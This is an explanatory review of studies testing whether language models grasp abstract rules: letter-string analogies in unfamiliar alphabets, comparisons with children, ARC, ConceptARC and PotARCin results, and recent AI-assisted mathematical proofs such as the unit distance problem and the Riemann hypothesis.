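Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), an earlier version of the reply, reports that GPT-4 with code solved 40 of 60 puzzles with a step of one and 30 of 60 with a step of two. It failed nine of the ten puzzles that required extending a sequence by a step of two. In those nine, it wrongly assumed that the step was one and did not use code to measure it. The puzzles were online before GPT-4's training data ended, but GPT-4 did just as well with a new alphabet, so contamination probably doesn't explain its success.

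### How much does counting explain?

Lewis and Mitchell reply that the puzzles don't require knowing a letter's position in the alphabet. To get from "ylk" to "ylw", a solver only needs to see that w comes next after k, not that k is the fourth letter. They add that Hofstadter and Mitchell deliberately kept arithmetic out of letter-string puzzles, and that turning letters into numbers brings it back.

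Their comprehension checks, adopted from Wu and colleagues, support them on this point. They showed each model a changed alphabet and asked which letter came after or before a given one. GPT-4 always identified the next letter, and it identified the previous letter 97% of the time when letters had moved. With symbols, it made no mistakes in either direction. Yet its accuracy fell most on the symbol puzzles, and those without complications asked only for the next or previous symbol. There were just 40 of these, but it is hard to see how poor counting could have caused the failures.

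The 10.8% result may explain what went wrong. GPT-4 could say that k follows l, but when shown the two letters, it often could not tell that they were one step apart. A solver needs to recognise that step to discover the rule, and to know which letter comes next to apply it. Webb and colleagues call the missing skill counting. With a step of one, however, it amounts to recognising that two letters are neighbours, which is close to what the puzzle was designed to test.

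Counting better explains why puzzles with a step of two are harder. GPT-4 without code did worse on them than on puzzles with a step of one, and so did the people Webb and colleagues tested. But GPT-3 lost accuracy on the scrambled alphabet even when Hodel and West kept the step at one.

The matrices are a more serious problem for the counting explanation. Filling the gap in a matrix whose rows are 6 6 6, then 9 9 9, then 8, a blank and 8 requires no counting. GPT-4 could also say where the blank was in all nine positions when Lewis and Mitchell checked, yet its accuracy fell on every type of matrix when the blank moved. Counting also does not explain why the order of two stories affected GPT-4's choice between them. The code experiment covered only scrambled letters, so it does not explain these other losses.

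The argument about counting stems from a disagreement about what analogical ability includes. Webb and colleagues take analogical ability to be finding a relation in one case and applying it to another, once the solver has the cases in a usable form. They treat counting and physical reasoning as separate skills, which may be weak in a machine that is good at analogy. They also point out that people solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that GPT-4 wrote the code without being told to.

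Lewis and Mitchell include the step that Webb and colleagues set aside. They hold that someone who has the abstract concept of a successor can apply it to any ordered list, so they test it on an unfamiliar one. GPT-4 with code passes on scrambled letters by Webb and colleagues' standard, but by Lewis and Mitchell's, the code did part of the work that the puzzle was meant to measure. Lewis and Mitchell's standard is closer to the question of whether models reason or recite, because it tests whether a model can apply the concept itself to unfamiliar material. Webb and colleagues' standard is more useful for predicting what a model with tools can do.

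### Children, adults and models

Claire Stevenson of the University of Amsterdam led a study, which Mitchell also worked on, comparing language models with children. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. The journal version was due in January 2026.

Everyone solved five short puzzles in the Latin alphabet, then matching puzzles in the Greek alphabet and in a list of keyboard symbols. The list included the run @ % ! ^ # ~, so if "@ %" changes to "@ !", then "^ #" changes to "^ ~". The researchers told the children that the Greek letters and symbols were a secret code. Each model took about 55 versions of the test, and its prompt included the ordered list and its earlier answers. The table shows the average percentage correct.

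| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models beat the children in the Latin alphabet, but all four scored well below them with symbols. The children clearly did not get worse with symbols, though the small rise in their scores was not statistically significant.

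Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models directly for the letters one or two places before or after a given one. Llama did badly at this with symbols, which could explain much of its failure on the symbol puzzles. Claude did about equally well in all three alphabets, but its accuracy on the analogies fell from 68% to 46%, so knowing the order of the symbols was evidently not enough to solve them. The models had no trouble with rules that only repeat a letter, which don't require knowing the order.

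The scoring affects the comparison. When "ab" changed to "ac", the models sometimes took the rule to be "replace the last letter with c" and answered "gc" where the expected answer was "gi", which the people never did. GPT-4o gave literal answers like this 13% of the time, and counting them as correct would raise its average over the three alphabets from 65% to 78%, above the children's 66%. But a literal answer avoids the abstraction the puzzles are meant to test, which is a good reason not to count it.

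The University of Amsterdam's press release *An 8 year old defeats AI* (2025) compares the children's 67% on symbols with 34% for AI, the average of the four models. It calls them "today's leading AI models", although they were more than a year old by then, and describes the result as a fundamental difference between human and artificial reasoning. The experiment cannot support so broad a claim, because Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, which left no room for a chain of thought, while the children could think before they answered.

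Lewis and Mitchell also used simple prompts without a chain of thought, and left reasoning models to future work. They and Webb's group agree that such prompts are the right test of analogical ability, so neither study shows how well the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 handle an unfamiliar alphabet. Those models might do much better, as o1 did on ciphers, since a chain of thought helped GPT-4 with the scrambled alphabet.

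## Do correct answers from newer reasoning models show that they have grasped the rule?

Correct answers alone do not show that a model has grasped the rule. Reasoning models now solve most of the puzzles in a well-known test of abstraction. But Mitchell's group found that the models sometimes rely on rules the puzzle designers never intended, and that a model can solve a puzzle and still fail other questions about the same rule. Some of those failures look like ordinary unreliability, and nobody has measured how often people would fail the same questions. Meanwhile, AI models have helped solve famous open problems in mathematics, which they could not have done by reciting known solutions.

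### ARC and ConceptARC

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. An ARC puzzle usually shows two to four pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. An answer is correct only if every square is right. Chollet designed the puzzles to require only basic knowledge of objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

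In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) created ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", because a shortcut might solve any single puzzle. Each puzzle has three test grids. For sameness, one puzzle requires keeping only the objects with the same shape, another keeping the lines that point the same way, and a third checking whether two halves of a grid match. A trick that works on one of these is unlikely to work on all three.

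Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) report in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* that GPT-4 solved 33% of the ConceptARC test grids and people solved 91%, with three guesses each. GPT-4 had detailed instructions and a worked example.

Reasoning models have since come close to the maximum score on the first version of ARC. With scores this high, the more useful question is how the models reach their answers.

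### Correct answers from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave ConceptARC to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The team, which included Mitchell, asked each model for both an answer grid and the rule behind it. They compared these with answers and rules that people had given in the original ConceptARC study. They then sorted the rules into those the designers intended, those that fit the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples.

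The models saw each grid as rows of digits, with an arbitrary digit for each colour. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour digit, and removing the first two. This rule happened to fit the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude instead chose the second smallest of the digits that appeared least often, and got the right answer.

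The table shows percentages for models that could also run Python code. The middle column counts intended rules whether or not the answer grid was correct.

| Solver and format | Correct grids | Intended rules | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6 | 57.3 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4 | 46.0 | 27.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
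| o3, images | 29.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9 | 14.4 | 39.4 |
| People, images | 73.0 | not known | 7.3 |

When the grids were given as text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini had found the intended rule. o3 solved slightly more grids than people did on their first guess, but was much more likely to give an unintended or wrong rule for a correct answer. This was not true of Claude, which found the intended rule about as often as o3 but made more mistakes in applying it.

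When the tasks were shown as images, accuracy understated how often the models had found the right rule. They often misread the size of a grid or the position of an object, which made the answer wrong even when they had the rule right. Gemini stated the intended rule four times as often as it produced a correct grid.

Unintended rules worked less well than intended ones, even though they fit every example and so were not errors. When o3 gave an unintended rule for a text puzzle, its answer grid was wrong 45% of the time, compared with 4% when it gave the intended rule. Harder puzzles may explain part of that difference, but it suggests that the judges were not only marking models down for not thinking like people.

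The comparison with people is less reliable. People saw images, and might also have used number tricks if given digits. The researchers had no rules from people who answered incorrectly, and could not classify 19% of the rules from people who answered correctly. A model's stated rule may also differ from the process that produced its answer, although more than 90% of the answer grids matched the stated rule.

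Beger and colleagues also ran a small test on a newer model, GPT-5.2, using puzzles from the first version of ARC. They replaced each digit with a symbol such as "?" or "&", which left the rules unchanged. Accuracy fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. These drops resemble the losses Wu and colleagues found when they changed the conditions of familiar tasks. Beger and colleagues call the test preliminary, and rows of symbols may simply be harder for a model to read. GPT-5.2 still kept about four-fifths of its accuracy, so most of its skill did not depend on the digits.

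### Five uses of one rule

A person who has grasped a rule can usually do more with it than solve the next example. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether the same is true of models. The name combines ARC with "Potemkin understanding", a term for success on a test that hides a failure to understand. After seeing a puzzle's examples, a model had to use the rule in five ways, each in a separate conversation:

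1. Write a program that carries out the rule.
2. Judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule, with no mistakes.
3. Invent a new pair that follows the rule.
4. Repair a pair that breaks the rule.
5. Work backwards from a finished grid to a starting grid that could have produced it.

The researchers used 400 published ARC puzzles and 50 new ones made by hand. They ran every test twice. The table shows the percentage of puzzles on which each model produced the correct grid in the ordinary test, and the percentage on which it passed all five other tests.

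| Model | Published: correct grid | Published: all five uses | New: correct grid | New: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31.0 | 6.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24.0 | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17.0 | 2.0 |

The score for correct grids on the published puzzles was a poor guide to the broader score for all five uses. Claude beat Kimi by 24 points on the first, but the two were about level on the second.

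Part of the drop from one score to the other is arithmetic. If a model has an 80% chance of passing each of the five tests, and the results are independent, its chance of passing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A model that is only moderately unreliable on each test can therefore have a low combined score.

Beger and colleagues reply that every model passed all five tests more often than this calculation predicts from its separate scores. On the published puzzles, Gemini passed all five 58% of the time, compared with a predicted 40%. If it had either fully grasped each rule or missed it completely, its combined score would have been close to 76%, its lowest score on any single test. The actual score was about halfway between these two figures, which suggests that Gemini's successes on the five tests had a common source, but that Gemini was also unreliable.

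The researchers' better answer is an experiment on 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tests. When they gave it each of the five tests once more, it failed at least one in 25.5% of trials. When they gave it a single kind of test five times, it failed at least once in 20.2% of trials. Varying the test revealed more failures, but not many more. Without the test of inventing a new pair, the two rates were almost the same, at 15.0% and 14.4%. Much of what PotARCin measures seems to be inconsistency from one attempt to the next. On the published puzzles, GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both.

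### Did the models contradict their own rules?

PotARCin can also compare a model's answers on other tests with the output of the program the model wrote. Beger and colleagues looked at cases in which the program was correct on the puzzle's own examples and test grid. On the published puzzles, when the model got another test wrong, its answer matched the program's output only 21% of the time. They conclude that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly.

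That percentage is less informative than it seems, because a wrong answer will almost always disagree with a correct program. The rate of such contradictions is more useful, and it was low. When a model had written a correct program, about 7% of its judgements, 10% of its invented pairs and 5% of its backwards solutions were both wrong and inconsistent with the program.

Because the questions were asked in separate conversations, a model could not look back at its program when it answered the others, and had to infer the rule again from the examples. A person who had just written down a rule would remember it. The contradictions therefore show that a model does not always infer the same rule, but they do not show that it would ignore a rule it had in front of it.

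### How much do the new puzzles show?

The scores of 1% to 8% on the new puzzles are the most striking, partly because the models could not have seen those puzzles in training. Developers have reportedly trained some models on the published puzzles, which could have raised the earlier scores. But the researchers estimate that the new puzzles are also harder than the first version of ARC, so both contamination and difficulty could have contributed to the drop.

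The researchers also did not formally study how people do on the new puzzles. They usually showed each puzzle to two or three colleagues who had not designed it, and kept it if at least one found the correct grid. They did not test people on all five uses, so the results do not show how far models fall short of people.

The models had most trouble rejecting pairs based on mistakes that people had made or that the puzzle's designer had invented. On the new puzzles, they accepted between 47% and 71% of these pairs. However, some puzzles allow more than one rule, so some of the supposed mistakes may follow another rule that fits the examples.

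The researchers mostly used low reasoning effort to save money. When they turned off Claude's thinking, its score for all five uses on the published puzzles fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. Allowing more thinking might therefore have raised the scores. The study also did not test the stronger models that have since replaced these.

### Ten test grids for each puzzle

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) found similar inconsistency with a simpler test. A team led by Philipp Mondorf of LMU Munich wrote a program that generates new puzzles for ConceptARC's 16 concepts. They checked 1,600 of these by hand and gave each one three examples and ten test grids. Two of the PotARCin researchers also worked on this study, so it is not a fully independent check.

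The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one grid for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. This 23% again falls between two extremes. If the model had fully grasped some rules and completely missed the others, it would have solved all ten grids for about 63% of the puzzles. If it had had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would have solved all ten for only about 1%.

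Faulty puzzles probably do not explain the result. For 69% of the puzzles, at least one of the models solved each of the ten grids. But Mondorf and colleagues tested only models with publicly available weights, and the strongest proprietary models may be more consistent.

They also found evidence of abstraction inside the models. In the middle and later layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that required the same kind of operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar internal activity even when the rules and scenes differed. At the layer where this pattern was strongest, visual similarity between the grids explained little of it. The model had therefore represented something more general than the surface of each puzzle. The researchers have not yet shown that it uses these representations to find its answers. They could test this by altering the representations, as other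 researchers did with OthelloGPT.

### What do AI proofs of open problems show?

The strongest evidence that models do more than recite comes from mathematics. The unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved, is to find how many pairs of points in a flat arrangement can be exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved it "in one shot", Quanta Magazine reported.

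A still more famous result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be distributed. Torres (2026) describes the proof in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The Lean community confirmed it the next day, and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the community's statement of "full confidence" in the result.

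A model cannot have memorised a proof that did not yet exist. It may have reused methods from its training text, as mathematicians reuse methods they have learned. But reusing a method to help solve an open problem is not recitation, because the method evidently works beyond familiar problems.

The unit distance result is better evidence of what a model can do alone, because the Riemann proof took months of work with an expert. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The unit distance result was not an isolated case. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

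Mitchell discussed the unit distance result with Quanta Magazine in July 2026, before the Riemann proof. She called the result creative and questioned what "transfer" means for a model trained on nearly all of mathematics. She also compared the result to EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that produced large numbers of combinations of ideas. Most were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. Mitchell did not know how much the new model worked this way, how many wrong paths it had tried, or how it had recognised the right one.

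The comparison with EURISKO is only partly convincing. OpenAI's model produced a proof, so it must have been able to develop a promising idea as well as generate many. Without the raw chain of thought, outsiders cannot tell how much of the work was trial and error, but a proof found through extensive search would still not be a recitation.

Mitchell's point about transfer is stronger. Solving an open problem does not show that a model can handle a subject unlike anything in its training, because the model may already have known all the methods it needed. But uncertainty about what a model already knew also makes it hard for critics to show that it has failed to transfer its knowledge.

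She also asked whether success in mathematics would extend to other fields, and recalled Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. That victory did not mean that the computer's methods would work elsewhere. This is a good reason not to infer general intelligence from mathematics alone. But the analogy is limited, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while OpenAI's model was general-purpose.

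A model could make real discoveries in mathematics and still be unreliable at inferring simple rules from a few examples on coloured grids. One correct proof solves an open problem, however many attempts failed before it, whereas PotARCin counts each failure. A mathematical problem also comes with precise definitions, while an ARC solver has to work out which of several possible rules the designer had in mind.
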